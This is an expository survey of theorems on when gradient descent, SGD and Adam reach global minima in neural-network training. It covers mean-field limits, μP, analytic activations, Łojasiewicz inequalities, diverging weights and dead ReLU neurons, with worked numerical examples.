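f(x) = (1/m) × [v₁σ(w₁·x) + … + v_mσ(w_m·x)]

Here σ is the activation, and each neuron has input weights w and an output weight v. Raising this output by 1 requires the neurons' average contribution to rise by 1, however wide the network is. The neurons therefore have to change substantially, which is feature learning, so a proof can't rely on weights staying near their starting values. Several groups found a way to analyse this in 2018, including Mei, Montanari and Nguyen in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* and Chizat and Bach in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized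 Models*.

### The neurons as a cloud

Each neuron is a point θ = (v, w) in a space with one coordinate for each of its weights. Swapping two neurons doesn't change the output, so the output depends only on the distribution μ of these points. As the width grows, the points can increasingly be described by their density, as physicists describe a gas, instead of by their individual positions. Physicists call this kind of description a mean-field limit.

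Each neuron's gradient contains the factor 1/m, so the analysis speeds up time by a factor of m. Under gradient flow on the squared loss, a neuron at θ then moves with velocity −∇J(θ), where

J(θ) = average over the data of (f(x) − y) × vσ(w·x)

and y is the target. J(θ) is the rate at which the loss changes when a small share of neurons like θ joins the network. If it is negative, more such neurons would help. The neurons affect one another only through the errors f(x) − y. The density follows the equation ∂μ/∂t = div(μ∇J), which also describes a fluid that flows without gaining or losing mass.

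Mei and colleagues proved that SGD follows this equation if each step uses a new example and the activation is bounded, which excludes ReLU. If the step size η is at most 1/m, then after T/η steps the actual loss differs from the predicted one by at most about e^(CT) × √(D/m) with high probability, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here D is the number of weights per neuron and C is a constant.

### Convex in the distribution, but not in the weights

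In the two-weight example, w = 4 and v = 0.5 fit both data points exactly, and so do w = 0.5 and v = 4. Halfway between them, both weights are 2.25 and the loss is 11.7, so the loss isn't convex in the weights. But a network with the first pair of weights in half its neurons and the second pair in the other half outputs the average of two perfect fits, so its loss is zero.

The same argument works in general. The output is linear in μ, and the usual losses are convex in the output, so the loss is convex in μ. Convexity rules out poor local minima only for a method that can change μ in any way, and gradient descent can't. Mei and colleagues point out that neurons, like molecules, can't jump. If the cloud consists of two separate parts, each part keeps its share of the neurons while the parts stay separate.

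The flow stops when J has zero slope at every neuron, but at a global minimum with ReLU neurons, J must also be zero at every neuron and nonnegative everywhere else. In the two-weight example, if every neuron starts with a negative w, all of them are dead and the output is zero. J is then −5 at w = v = 1, so putting a few neurons there would lower the loss, but there are none nearby and the cloud never moves.

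An algorithm could instead search for the point with the lowest J and place a new neuron there. Chizat and Bach note that this search is NP-hard for ReLU-type activations.

### The theorem of Chizat and Bach

Chizat and Bach proved that the cloud avoids such traps if it starts with neurons in every direction. Their main theorem has the following conditions.

- The loss is a smooth convex function of the network's output, such as the squared or logistic loss.
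- Multiplying all of a neuron's weights by a positive number λ multiplies its contribution by λ². A ReLU neuron has this property, with one factor from v and one from w.
- The starting distribution lies within some ball, and any continuous path from a small sphere around the origin to a large one passes through the region it covers. A uniform distribution over a sphere meets this condition, but no finite set of neurons does.
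- J satisfies a technical regularity condition, which Chizat and Bach believe doesn't matter in practice.
- The flow converges to some limiting distribution.

The limit is then a global minimum, so its loss is the lowest that a network of this form can reach with any number of neurons. As the width and training time of a finite network go to infinity, in either order, its loss tends to the same value.

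The theorem assumes that the flow converges. Chizat and Bach would be surprised if it didn't, but they could not rule that out.

ReLU needs a workaround because its kink makes the slope of J jump. Chizat and Bach cover a variant in which each input weight θ enters as θ|θ| and each neuron has a fixed output sign. The review *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (Bach and Chizat, 2021) mentions a result for ordinary ReLU under stronger assumptions about the data and the initialization. A sigmoid neuron's output scales only with its output weight v, so sigmoid networks need a different initialization, in which every v is zero and the input weights cover the whole space.

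### Why covering every direction is enough

Bach and Chizat give a short proof for smooth activations. It describes each neuron by its direction and its length r, and defines the mass in a set of directions as the sum of r² over the neurons there, divided by m. The flow turns the neurons and also makes them longer or shorter:

d(r²)/dt = −4J × r²

where J is evaluated at the neuron's direction, with length 1. Mass grows exponentially in directions where J is negative and shrinks where J is positive.

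1. The turning is a smooth, reversible map of the sphere of directions to itself. It can crowd directions together or spread them out, but it can't tear a hole. A cloud that covers every direction at the start therefore still does so at any later time, though some directions may have very little mass.
2. Suppose the flow converges to a limit that isn't a global minimum. Then J is negative in some directions. The regularity condition allows the proof to choose a set of directions K where J is at most some negative number −c, with J sloping down into K all along its edge.
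3. Late in training, the slope carries neurons into K and never out, and J is below −c/2 throughout K. The mass in K then grows at least as fast as e^(2ct).
4. Since K contains some mass, that mass grows without limit, which contradicts the assumption that the flow converges.

In the two-weight example, suppose that nearly all neurons are dead and one in a million has length 1 and w = v. While the output is close to zero, J is −2.5 in that direction, so the mass there grows like e^(10t) and reaches order one at about t = 1.4. Even a tiny initial share is enough for this growth, because the delay increases only with the logarithm of the inverse of that share.

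Mei and colleagues give an example of why the scaling condition matters. They trained 800 neurons to distinguish two Gaussian clouds with the same centre but different spreads, using an activation that falls and then rises. They compared two Gaussian initializations, one four times as wide as the other. One led to a low loss and the other to a high loss, as the mean-field equation predicted. Both initial distributions cover every direction, but the neurons have no output weights, so those in a useful direction can't simply increase their contribution.

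### What the random start does

In the theorem of Du and colleagues, the random initialization helps only while the weights stay close to it, whereas Chizat and Bach's theorem lets neurons move any distance. The initialization there only has to place some neurons in every direction, and gradient flow preserves this coverage.

The mean-field theorem also doesn't require interpolation, so it can be applied to the population loss and to data that no network fits exactly. In this respect it is closer to language-model training than the kernel theorems are, although it covers only one hidden layer.

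This result gives no guarantee for any particular finite width. Full coverage of all directions is also hard to approximate with a finite number of neurons. With 100 weights per neuron, only about one random direction in 20 million lies within 60 degrees of a given direction.

Experiments suggest that far fewer neurons are enough, since neurons can turn towards useful directions. Chizat and Bach trained ReLU networks on two-dimensional inputs with targets from a teacher network of four neurons. Training failed with 5 neurons but succeeded with 10 and with 100. Bach and Chizat repeated the test with 100-dimensional inputs and a teacher of 10 neurons, using 30 runs per width. The success rate quickly approached 1 as the width rose above 10. Since the targets come from a small network, these tests give little evidence of how many neurons real data would need.

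### How long, and how wide?

Bach and Chizat note that their theorem gives no bound on the training time and applies only to networks with a single hidden layer. They also note that the known bounds on the necessary width grow exponentially with the training time.

The bound of Mei and colleagues contains the factor e^(CT), so the width needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the training time T. If C were 1, extending the guarantee from T = 5 to T = 10 would take a network 22,000 times as wide. They don't expect a general improvement, because their assumptions allow unstable training, in which small differences between a finite network and its infinite-width limit grow.

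They avoid the problem in the special case of two Gaussian clouds with the same centre. With a suitable increasing activation and enough input coordinates, SGD comes within any chosen margin of the lowest population loss with high probability. The number of steps is proportional to the number of input coordinates and doesn't depend on the width, as long as the width exceeds a constant times the number of coordinates. The proof doesn't show how the training time depends on the margin.

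Mei and colleagues also prove a general result for a modified SGD that adds Gaussian noise to every weight at each step and pulls the weights towards zero. The noise spreads neurons everywhere, so the starting distribution no longer has to cover every direction. The modified flow has a single resting point, and with weak enough noise SGD comes close to the lowest value of the loss plus the penalty on large weights. But their proof suggests a training time exponential in D, the number of weights per neuron. Since the required width is exponential in the training time, the guarantee could need a width doubly exponential in D.

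Later work proved explicit convergence rates for two-layer networks, some of them for noisy training of this kind, according to *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

### Linear networks and conservation laws

Convergence theory can account for time, width and finite steps all together in the simpler case of two-layer linear networks. *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (Zhang and Peyré, 2026) keeps the division by m but drops the activation. Its proof relies on quantities that stay constant during training.

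The idea is easiest to see with one input and one output. Let p be the average of w² over the neurons, q the average of v², and r the average of vw, which is the factor by which the network multiplies its input. If the target factor is b and the loss is ½(r − b)², gradient flow gives

dr/dt = −(p + q)(r − b)

Training stalls if p and q both shrink to zero, but this cannot happen in a very wide network whose weights start independent with variance s. Such a network starts with p = q = s and r = 0. Since p − q and pq − r² stay constant during training, p and q both remain equal to √(r² + s²), which is never below s. The loss therefore falls at least as fast as e^(−4st).

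A single neuron lacks this protection because its pq always equals r². If it starts with v = −w and b is positive, it converges to the saddle at the origin, as in the earlier example of a deep linear network. Two neurons with different ratios of v to w are enough to make pq larger than r², which prevents the flow from stalling.

With many inputs and outputs, the second moments of all the weights form a matrix whose size doesn't depend on the width. Peyré (2026), in *Mean field conservation laws*, explains that the conserved quantities are the eigenvalues of this matrix after flipping the sign of the rows for the output weights. These conserved quantities keep the relevant blocks of the matrix from shrinking too far. The rate becomes 4sκ, where κ is the constant in a PL inequality for the loss as a function of the network's overall matrix.

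Zhang and Peyré show that a network of finite width keeps nearly the same rate if its width is at least a constant times the total number of inputs and outputs. That total is 3,082 for CIFAR-10, and the required width doesn't grow with the number of training images. They also prove convergence for ordinary gradient descent with an explicit limit on the step size.

Convergence still depends on which directions the initial neurons cover. If every neuron connects only the first input to the first output, while the target connects the second input to the second output, gradient flow never changes the weights. For deep linear residual networks, Zhang and Peyré prove the same kind of convergence only when the products of layers stay well behaved, which isn't guaranteed.

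### More layers

Dividing every layer's sum by the width m doesn't work in deep networks. With random weights centred on zero, a sum of m terms has a typical size of √m, so dividing by m shrinks the signal at each layer by a factor of √m, which is 100 at a width of 10,000. Chen and colleagues report that Pham and Nguyen proved global convergence for three layers in 2021, but that networks with more than four layers start at a stationary point in the infinite-width limit.

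The maximal update parametrisation (μP), which Yang and Hu introduced in 2020, avoids this. It gives the hidden weights a variance of 1/m, about the same as He scaling, and only the output weights a much smaller variance of 1/m². It also sets a separate step size for each kind of layer, so that the change in every layer's features neither vanishes nor explodes as the width grows. For a two-layer network, μP amounts to dividing by m.

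Chen and colleagues study infinitely wide fully connected networks of any depth under μP. They assume a smooth activation, such as tanh, sigmoid or SiLU, and training inputs whose inner products are all non-zero and differ in size. Almost all inputs drawn from a continuous distribution meet this condition on inner products. They prove that the features of the training examples stay linearly independent in every layer after any number of steps.

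The update of the output layer is a sum over the examples of each example's error signal times its features. If the features are linearly independent, this sum can be zero only if every error signal is zero, so if the weights stop changing at some step, the network has reached a global minimum.

In the proof, when the features in one layer change, the next layer's random initial matrix turns the change into a new Gaussian quantity with the same covariance. Independent changes therefore stay independent from layer to layer, and the activation can't make them cancel.

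This is weaker than the result of Chizat and Bach in one important way. The theorem rules out stopping at a poor point but not converging to one, because gradient descent usually approaches its limit without ever reaching it, and features that are independent after every step could still become dependent in the limit. With the logistic loss, the error signals are never exactly zero, so the theorem implies only that training never stops.

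Chen and colleagues checked their predictions on networks with three hidden layers and widths from 8 to 4,096, trained on ten CIFAR-10 images. μP was the only parametrization they tested in which the features both changed substantially and stayed clearly independent as the width grew. Ten images are an easy test, because independence is harder to maintain among the 50,000 in the full training set.

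Akiyama (2025), in *Block Coordinate Descent for Neural Networks Provably Finds Global Minima*, replaces SGD with a method that trains one layer at a time towards auxiliary targets, and proves that it converges at any depth. The proof only covers training sets with no more examples than input coordinates, which rules out CIFAR-10.

In *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, Yao, Wu and Gao (2025) let both the depth L and the width of a residual network go to infinity, and scale each layer's correction by 1/√L. They prove that SGD training approaches a limiting process, and that the error from finite depth shrinks like 1/L. This describes how a very large network trains, but it doesn't show that the loss reaches its minimum.

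### Do real networks behave like the limit?

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers and language models under μP at many widths. If networks above some width all behave alike, they are probably close to the infinite-width limit, which nobody can train directly. The table gives the approximate widths at which the loss curves nearly agreed.

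| Task | Passes over the data | Width |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, 5 million small images | 1 | 128 |
| ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes | 4 | 512 |
| Wikitext-103, text from Wikipedia | 1 | 4,000 |

These widths are realistic. ResNet-18 has up to 512 channels, and the language model GPT-3 has a width of 12,288. On CIFAR-5m, wide networks also gave nearly the same outputs for individual test images, and their internal representations and sharpness agreed. Vyas and colleagues did not find this consistency under neural tangent kernel scaling, so the result may not hold for networks trained with other settings.

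On harder tasks, the agreement held early in training and then gradually broke down, with the narrowest networks falling behind first. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks still gave a higher loss than a single wide network, so most of the gap wasn't due to random initialization. The necessary width therefore grows with training time, as in the bounds of Mei and colleagues, but much more slowly than e^(2CT).

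Networks of different widths agreed less closely when they were trained with repeated passes over the same data. On 200,000 images from CIFAR-5m, their test results converged as width increased, but their training losses did not, even at the largest widths. The training losses were close to zero by then, and Vyas and colleagues compared them on a logarithmic scale, which makes small differences look large. Geiping and colleagues also trained their ResNet-18 with repeated passes, 300 in total, so the infinite-width limit may predict its test accuracy better than it predicts the final training loss.

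Yao and colleagues compared residual networks with their infinite limit after 30 passes over CIFAR-10. The gap shrank roughly like 1/L + 1/m, where L is the depth and m is the width, so the limit can still be useful after repeated passes if both are large.

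## Ordinary-width networks with smooth activations

The guarantees for nonlinear networks covered so far rely on extreme or infinite width. Another group of theorems relies mainly on the activation being analytic, which means that a power series describes it near every point. Tanh, the sigmoid, softplus and GELU are analytic, but ReLU isn't because of its kink. A network built from analytic parts is an analytic function of its weights, and such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of zero volume. If a bad event occurs exactly where such a function is zero, then finding one setting of the weights that avoids it is enough to prove that a random start does too.

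Take two training examples with inputs 1 and 2, and two hidden tanh neurons with input weights a and b. The output weights can be chosen to fit any pair of targets unless the determinant tanh(a)·tanh(2b) − tanh(b)·tanh(2a) is zero. It is zero only if a or b is zero or both have the same absolute value. Gaussian initialization avoids these four lines in the (a, b) plane with probability one. Close to the lines, a fit exists but can require very large output weights. With a = 1 and b = 1.01, the determinant is about −0.003, and fitting the targets 1 and −1 takes output weights of about −584 and 583.

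### Training only the last layer

Kawaguchi and Huang (2019), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks*, used this argument to prove a guarantee for networks "of practical sizes". Apart from logarithms and terms in the depth, their networks need about as many weights as the number of training examples, n, times the number of outputs. Earlier theorems needed higher powers of n, such as n⁸. They also proved that a network with fewer weights than that product can't fit every dataset. For CIFAR-10 the product is 500,000, and ResNet-18 has over 20 times as many weights.

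Kawaguchi and Huang let each weight have its own step size. Their proof depends on setting it to zero for every weight outside the output layer, so the hidden layers keep their random initial values. If the last hidden layer has at least n neurons, its outputs on the n examples are linearly independent with high probability, so some output weights fit every target. Finding them is a convex problem, and the error of gradient descent falls like 1/t after t steps. Gradient descent reaches a global minimum for the whole network, but only because training the output layer alone is enough. The theorem doesn't describe a run that trains all the layers.

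The number of steps is also proportional to the squared distance from the starting output weights to a solution, and the proof doesn't limit that distance. In the tanh example it is about 680,000. In their experiments, a ResNet-18 variant trained in the ordinary way reached 100% training accuracy even on 50,000 images of random noise with random labels. Ordinary training evidently works at this size, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

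### A condition on the starting point

Chatterjee (2026), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, a revision of a 2022 paper, analyses the training of all layers. The idea is to require the PL inequality only in a ball around the start. Let α be the largest constant for which ‖∇F‖² ≥ αF at every point within distance r of the start. By the path-length estimate used for very wide networks, gradient flow then travels at most 2√(F(0)/α). If this is less than r, the flow can never leave the ball. The condition is therefore

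4F(0) < r²α

When the condition holds, the flow converges to a point in the ball with zero loss, and the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−αt). Chatterjee proves the same for full-batch gradient descent with small enough steps.

For the two-weight network without its ReLU, F = 1.25(vw − 2)², and ‖∇F‖² is 5(v² + w²) times F. At w = 0 and v = 3, the loss is 5. Every point within r = 1.5 of this start is at least 1.5 from the origin, so α is 11.25 and r²α is 25.3, which exceeds the required 4F(0) = 20. The flow ends nearby, at w = 0.65 and v = 3.07. From w = 0 and v = 2, no radius satisfies the condition, but the flow still converges.

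Chatterjee's conditions for deep networks have the same form. The first layer and all biases start at zero, the weights between hidden layers start positive, and the output weights start above an explicit threshold. The positive weights stop the contributions of different paths through the network from cancelling. The activations must be smooth and strictly increasing, which includes tanh but excludes GELU, because GELU decreases over part of its negative range. Under these conditions, gradient descent reaches zero loss at any fixed width and depth.

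Chatterjee's guarantee requires the training inputs to be linearly independent, so there can't be more examples than input coordinates. For CIFAR-10, that means at most 3,072 of the 50,000 training images. Chatterjee makes no claim about the usual case, where there are many more examples than coordinates. The condition is also restrictive because a single neuron can already fit any targets on linearly independent inputs.

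With an ordinary Gaussian start, Chatterjee can guarantee success only with a positive probability, which may be very small. The proof requires every weight after the first layer to be positive and fairly large. For a network with two hidden layers of five neurons, 30 weights must each be at least 4.5 standard deviations above zero, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶². The true success rate is higher, because this condition is sufficient but not necessary for success. In Chatterjee's experiments at this width, Gaussian starts didn't consistently reach zero training error, while the positive start steadily reduced the loss by several orders of magnitude. Gaussian starts did better at width 10.

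### The same condition with SGD

An and Lu (2023) extended Chatterjee's result to SGD in *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent under a local Łojasiewicz condition*. They assume that the variance of the sampling noise is at most a constant times the loss, as it is for very wide networks, and that the loss stays above some positive level near the edge of the ball. With a small constant step size, the expected loss then shrinks by a fixed factor per step while SGD remains in the ball.

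A few unlucky mini-batches can still push SGD out of the ball. An and Lu bound this probability by a constant times the starting loss, so if that loss is low enough, SGD stays in the ball and reaches zero loss with probability close to 1. At a higher starting loss, the bound can exceed 1 and guarantee nothing. At Chatterjee's positive start, the loss equals the mean squared target, so whether the bound is useful there depends on the constants. For neural networks, An and Lu verify their extra assumption only on a restricted set of weights, which they admit looks somewhat artificial.

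They also give an example in which the noise is bounded but doesn't fade, the step sizes shrink as Robbins and Monro prescribed, and the weights are certain to leave the ball. But the example rotates every noise vector into the direction of the first one, so after the first draw the noise, unlike mini-batch noise, no longer averages to zero. With unbiased noise, the second Robbins–Monro condition keeps the total push from the noise finite. SGD might still leave the ball in that case, but the example doesn't show that it must.

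### Almost every start

The convergence theorem in Wang (2026), *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, requires neither a special initialization nor a low initial loss. It covers full-batch gradient descent with a fixed step size on the squared loss. The network is a stack of blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input, followed by an output layer. The theorem makes five assumptions.

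- **Data:** The training inputs come from a distribution with a density, which rules out exact coincidences. The targets can be anything. Images with a little added noise satisfy this, but text doesn't do so directly, because its tokens come from a finite list.
- **Analytic blocks:** Feed-forward and convolutional blocks with tanh, GELU or SiLU qualify. So do softmax attention, and layer and batch normalisation with the usual small constant in the denominator.
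- **Polynomial smoothness:** The gradients of each block at two points differ by at most the distance between the points times a polynomial in the sizes of the weights. The two-weight loss satisfies this condition, unlike β-smoothness and (L0, L1)-smoothness, because its curvature is a polynomial in v and w. Sums, products and compositions preserve the property, so it is enough to check the individual blocks.
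- **Width:** Some layer must have more weights than there are training examples times outputs, and its gradients must be linearly independent for at least one choice of inputs. A pre-normalised transformer, which normalises the input of each block, qualifies if the hidden layer of its last feed-forward block is wider than that product. The other layers can be narrow.
- **Local dissipativity:** Near some stationary point w*, wherever the gradient is longer than a chosen tolerance ε, ∇F(w)·(w − w*) ≥ −ρ‖∇F(w)‖² for some constant ρ.

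The dissipativity condition keeps the weights from running away. A descent step may carry them further from w*, but only by an amount tied to the squared gradient, and the sum of the squared gradients can't exceed a multiple of the starting loss. The weights therefore stay within a distance R of w*, where

R² = ‖w₀ − w*‖² + (4ρ + 2) F(w₀)/δ

if ρ is positive. Here δ is a safety margin between 0 and 2. The polynomial smoothness bound, evaluated over this ball, gives a finite smoothness constant β. The step size must be at most (2 − δ)/β, and at most 1.

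Wang concludes that, from almost every starting point, gradient descent reaches a point where the gradient has norm at most ε. The step size must avoid finitely many exceptional values, and the blocks may need rescaling once, before training, by a factor arbitrarily close to 1.

### A PL inequality that changes along the path

Until the gradient falls below ε, each step also satisfies

‖∇F(wₜ)‖² ≥ (2μₜ/n) F(wₜ)

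where μₜ is the smallest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel at step t. In the theorems for very wide networks, the kernel hardly changes, so one constant works for the whole run. Wang lets the kernel change freely and proves only that μₜ is positive at every step. The argument has two steps.

1. The determinant of the kernel is an analytic function of the weights and inputs. The width assumption supplies a case where it isn't zero. For almost all data, it is therefore zero only on a set of weights with zero volume.
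2. A step of gradient descent is an analytic map of the weights. Unless η is one of the exceptional values, the map doesn't flatten any region with positive volume. As in the proof that gradient descent avoids strict saddles, the starting points that ever land on the bad set therefore also have zero volume.

The set to avoid is much larger here than in the proof about saddles, since it contains every point where the kernel is singular.

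A positive μₜ at every step is a weak guarantee, because μₜ may shrink during training. The table shows how the loss changes if each step removes a given share of it.

| Share of the loss removed at step t | Loss left after 1,000 steps | Loss left in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 50.05% | 50% |

In the last row, every step reduces the loss, but the loss never falls below half its initial value. Wang's theorem allows all three cases, and Wang notes that a shrinking μₜ can slow convergence from exponential to polynomial.

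The final bound on the gradient is also hard to turn into a bound on the loss. With n = 50,000 and ε = 0.01, the inequality gives a loss of at most 2.5/μ, so μ, the kernel's smallest eigenvalue, would have to exceed 25 to guarantee a loss below 0.1.

### How long it takes

The theorem does bound how long the gradient norm can stay above ε, at most 2F(w₀)/(δηε²) steps. For a starting loss of 1, δ = 1, η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that is 200,000 steps, less than twice the 117,000 steps of the ResNet-18 run. However, the theorem allows η = 0.1 only if β is at most 10, and β depends on R, which depends on ρ.

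Wang proves that every continuously differentiable loss satisfies the dissipativity condition with some ρ of at most R/ε. With ρ = R/ε and the same numbers as before, the formula for R gives at least 400. For a chain of 18 single weights, with loss ½(w₁w₂⋯w₁₈ − 1)², the curvature in one weight is the squared product of the other 17, a polynomial of degree 34. Wang's formula for β evaluates such a polynomial with every weight at size R or more, which gives at least 10⁸⁸. A step size of 10⁻⁸⁸ is far too small to train the network.

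The local geometry could be much more favourable. If the loss is convex near w*, ρ can be zero and R stays modest. Wang also estimates the constants for Xavier initialisation, which gives an a × b weight matrix an expected squared length of 2ab/(a + b). This is less than twice the smaller dimension, so a single very wide layer with narrow inputs and outputs doesn't make the weights much longer. With depth L and smaller dimensions of at most r, and some assumptions about the loss and the position of w*, R grows like √(rL) and β at most like a power of 1 + √(rL). Wang doesn't give the exponent, which depends on the architecture. For L = 18 and r = 512, √(rL) is 96, so each extra unit in the exponent lowers the guaranteed step size by a factor of about 100. The estimate also needs a tolerance ε of at least the order of 1/√(rL), or about 0.01 in this example. Wang gives formulas for these constants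 but doesn't measure them in real networks.

The theorem limits the time needed to reach a small gradient, but not the time needed to reach a low loss. It covers all starting points except a set of zero volume, and training from a start very close to that set can be arbitrarily slow. In Shamir's networks of width 1, for example, the kernel is a sum of squared products of weights, which is positive from almost every start, yet training takes a number of steps exponential in the depth.

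### Stationary points outside the excluded set

A companion theorem states that every stationary point outside a set of zero volume is a global minimum with zero loss. This follows directly from the PL-type inequality, which forces the loss to be zero when the gradient is zero and μ is positive.

This does not rule out convergence to poor minima, because the excluded set may contain all of them. The stationary points of any non-constant analytic loss have zero volume. Consider a model with a single weight and output w³ − 3w, trained on one example with target 10. The loss is ½(w³ − 3w − 10)², and its stationary points are w = −1, w = 1 and w = 2.61, with losses of 32, 72 and 0. The kernel is (3w² − 3)², which is zero only at −1 and 1. Outside these two points, the only stationary point is the global minimum. But gradient flow from any start below 1 converges to w = −1 and a loss of 32. Unless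 it starts at −1, it never reaches that point, so the kernel stays positive throughout.

The model has too few weights to meet Wang's width assumption, so it doesn't rule out a stronger theorem. But it shows that the facts Wang proves don't by themselves imply convergence to a global minimum. Wang makes the same point, warning that gradient descent may approach stationary points in the excluded set from outside the set.

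### How ordinary is the width?

If we count only ten outputs for CIFAR-10, the last feed-forward block would need more than 500,000 hidden neurons, about a thousand times the 512 channels of ResNet-18. Wang acknowledges that the bound may not be sharp. The proof for this block uses only n of its neurons, so a width of 50,000 would probably be enough. That is far less than the 4 × 10³⁷ that the mildest theorem for deep ReLU networks requires in every layer, but still far wider than ordinary networks. A network trained on Pythia's 300 billion tokens could not realistically meet the assumption.

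The result doesn't cover SGD either. The zero-volume argument would probably carry over, because for a given mini-batch each SGD step is also an analytic map. But the proof that the weights stay in a ball relies on the loss falling at every step, which SGD doesn't guarantee. Wang leaves SGD, Adam, Muon, weight decay and changing step sizes to future work.

### Adam, momentum and settling down

Analytic losses have another useful property, named after the mathematicians Krzysztof Kurdyka and Stanisław Łojasiewicz. Near any stationary point w*, the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz inequality gives

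‖∇F(w)‖ ≥ c |F(w) − F(w*)|^θ

for some positive c and some exponent θ from ½ up to, but not including, 1. With θ = ½ and w* a global minimum, this is the PL inequality. For the loss w⁴, the exponent is ¾. The inequality compares the loss with its value at the nearby stationary point, which may be a poor one. It helps to show that the weights settle down, but not that they settle somewhere good. Without it, gradient flow on a smooth loss can circle forever around a ring of stationary points.

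In *Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods*, Ibragimov and Jentzen (2026) apply this inequality to Adam, momentum, RMSprop and eight related methods, but not Muon. They write each update as a step size times a matrix times a mixture of the current gradient and a running average of past gradients. For Adam, the matrix contains the separate adjustment for each weight. If the weights stay bounded, so do the gradients, and the matrix can then neither grow without bound nor shrink to zero. They prove that every bounded run converges to a single stationary point. Earlier proofs for Adam on such losses had to tie the momentum setting to the step size, which practitioners don't do.

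The theorem applies to fully connected networks with analytic activations and the squared loss. Its other conditions are restrictive, since the gradients must be exact and the step size must shrink like t^(−ν) with ν above ¾ and at most 1. The bound on the gap between the current loss and its limit is inversely proportional to the sum 1 + 2^(−ν) + … + t^(−ν), which grows slowly. After 117,000 steps, training ten times longer improves the bound by less than a factor of two.

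Exact gradients matter especially for Adam. Ibragimov and Jentzen note that Adam can fail to converge even on simple convex problems with one weight, and the known failures involve gradients that change from step to step, as mini-batch gradients do. For plain SGD on analytic losses, they cite an earlier convergence proof.

### When the weights go to infinity

The assumption that the weights stay bounded can fail. Take a single sigmoid neuron with output 1/(1 + e^(−w)) and one example with target 1. The output approaches 1 as w grows but never reaches it, so the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero, but no finite weight makes it zero. Gradient flow from w = 0 gives the following values.

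| Weight w | Flow time | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 12 | 0.036 |
| 3 | 268 | 0.0011 |
| 5 | 11,500 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 243 million | 0.000000001 |

The weight goes to infinity, but only logarithmically. Late in the run, training ten times longer adds about 1.15 to the weight and divides the loss by ten. In any practical run, the weight would seem to have nearly converged.

Kranz, Gallon and colleagues (2025) proved in *SAD Neural Networks* that when a fully connected network is trained by gradient flow, either the weights converge to a stationary point, or the length of the weight vector goes to infinity while the loss converges to a definite value. The theorem covers tanh, sigmoid, softplus, GELU and several other activations, with the squared loss or binary cross-entropy, and it holds for the training loss and for many population losses. The proof uses a branch of logic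 that studies functions built from polynomials, exponentials, integrals and similar operations. Such functions can't oscillate infinitely often, which rules out weights that stay bounded but never converge.

The loss can therefore settle at only finitely many values. Once it falls below the second-lowest, it must converge to the lowest. In the one-weight model with target 10, the possible values are 0, 32 and 72, so any flow whose loss falls below 32 ends at zero loss. Nobody knows the gap between the two lowest values for a real network, so the result describes how a successful run ends but doesn't help predict whether a run will succeed.

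The sigmoid neuron cannot reach its minimum loss because its target is at the edge of the activation's range. Kranz and colleagues found that the same happens with ordinary targets. Two GELU neurons with input weights h and −h, and equal output weights of about 1.25/h², compute roughly x² when h is small. With h = 0.1, the output weights are 125 and the error at x = 1 is 0.17%. With h = 0.01, they are 12,500 and the error is 0.0017%. No finite weights give x² exactly, because a GELU network's output grows at most linearly with its input, and x² grows faster.

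They proved that this holds for every polynomial target of degree two or more, provided that the network is large enough to approximate the target and the dataset is large enough for that network. The loss can then get arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it, and the weights go to infinity in any flow that gets below the margin. This is consistent with the theorems for networks whose last hidden layer has at least n neurons, because those networks can fit n examples exactly. The divergence result concerns a fixed network with too much data to fit exactly, and language models are closer to this case.

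Kranz and colleagues also trained small networks with three hidden layers on polynomials, using SGD and Adam. The weights grew as the loss fell, even from ordinary random initializations, which the theorem doesn't cover. They saw the same growth when they trained networks to solve two differential equations and to classify handwritten digits. This is consistent with the theory, but a finite run can't show that the weights would go to infinity.

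Their proof applies only to gradient flow, because they can't control the curvature along an unbounded path well enough to handle finite or noisy steps. The result for polynomials also fails for ReLU networks, where a global minimum exists. Weight decay removes the divergence, because its penalty on large weights guarantees that the combined objective has a minimum. Geiping and colleagues used weight decay in their ResNet-18 run, so the weights should not have grown without limit.

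## ReLU networks that fail to reach the global minimum

The guarantees for analytic activations hold because the bad starting points have zero volume. With ReLU they have positive volume, because a neuron whose pre-activation is negative on every input outputs zero, and still does after any small enough change to its weights. Random initialization therefore produces some of these dead neurons with positive probability. Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2025) use this in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* to prove that, if the data cannot be fitted exactly, SGD and Adam miss the lowest training loss with a probability that tends to one as the network grows.

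### Neurons that start dead

Suppose a neuron computes max(0, wx + b) for inputs x between 0 and 1, with the weight w and bias b drawn independently from a standard Gaussian. The neuron is dead, meaning it outputs 0 for every input, if wx + b is negative on the whole interval. Since wx + b is a straight line in x, this happens when it is negative at both ends, which means b < 0 and w + b < 0. These conditions cover 135 of the 360 degrees in the (w, b) plane, so the neuron is dead with probability 3/8. Among ten such neurons, an average of 3.75 are dead, and at least one is dead with probability 1 − (5/8)¹⁰, or about 0.99.

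A dead neuron receives no gradient. Do, Hannibal and Jentzen prove that a neuron that is dead from the start of training stays dead under any method that changes a weight only after it has had a nonzero gradient. This covers plain SGD, momentum, Adagrad, RMSprop, Adam and several variants, with any step sizes, even negative ones. Momentum has no earlier updates to carry over, and Adam only rescales a running average of past gradients, which is zero.

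The number of dead neurons can therefore rise during training but never fall. A large step can kill a neuron. For example, in the two-weight network at w = v = 3, an SGD step with η = 0.2 on the example with input 1 and target 2 moves w to −1.2.

The theorem doesn't cover weight decay, because weight decay moves weights whose gradient is zero. But weight decay wouldn't help in the scalar example. If b and w + b are both negative, they stay negative whether w and b shrink by the same factor or only w shrinks.

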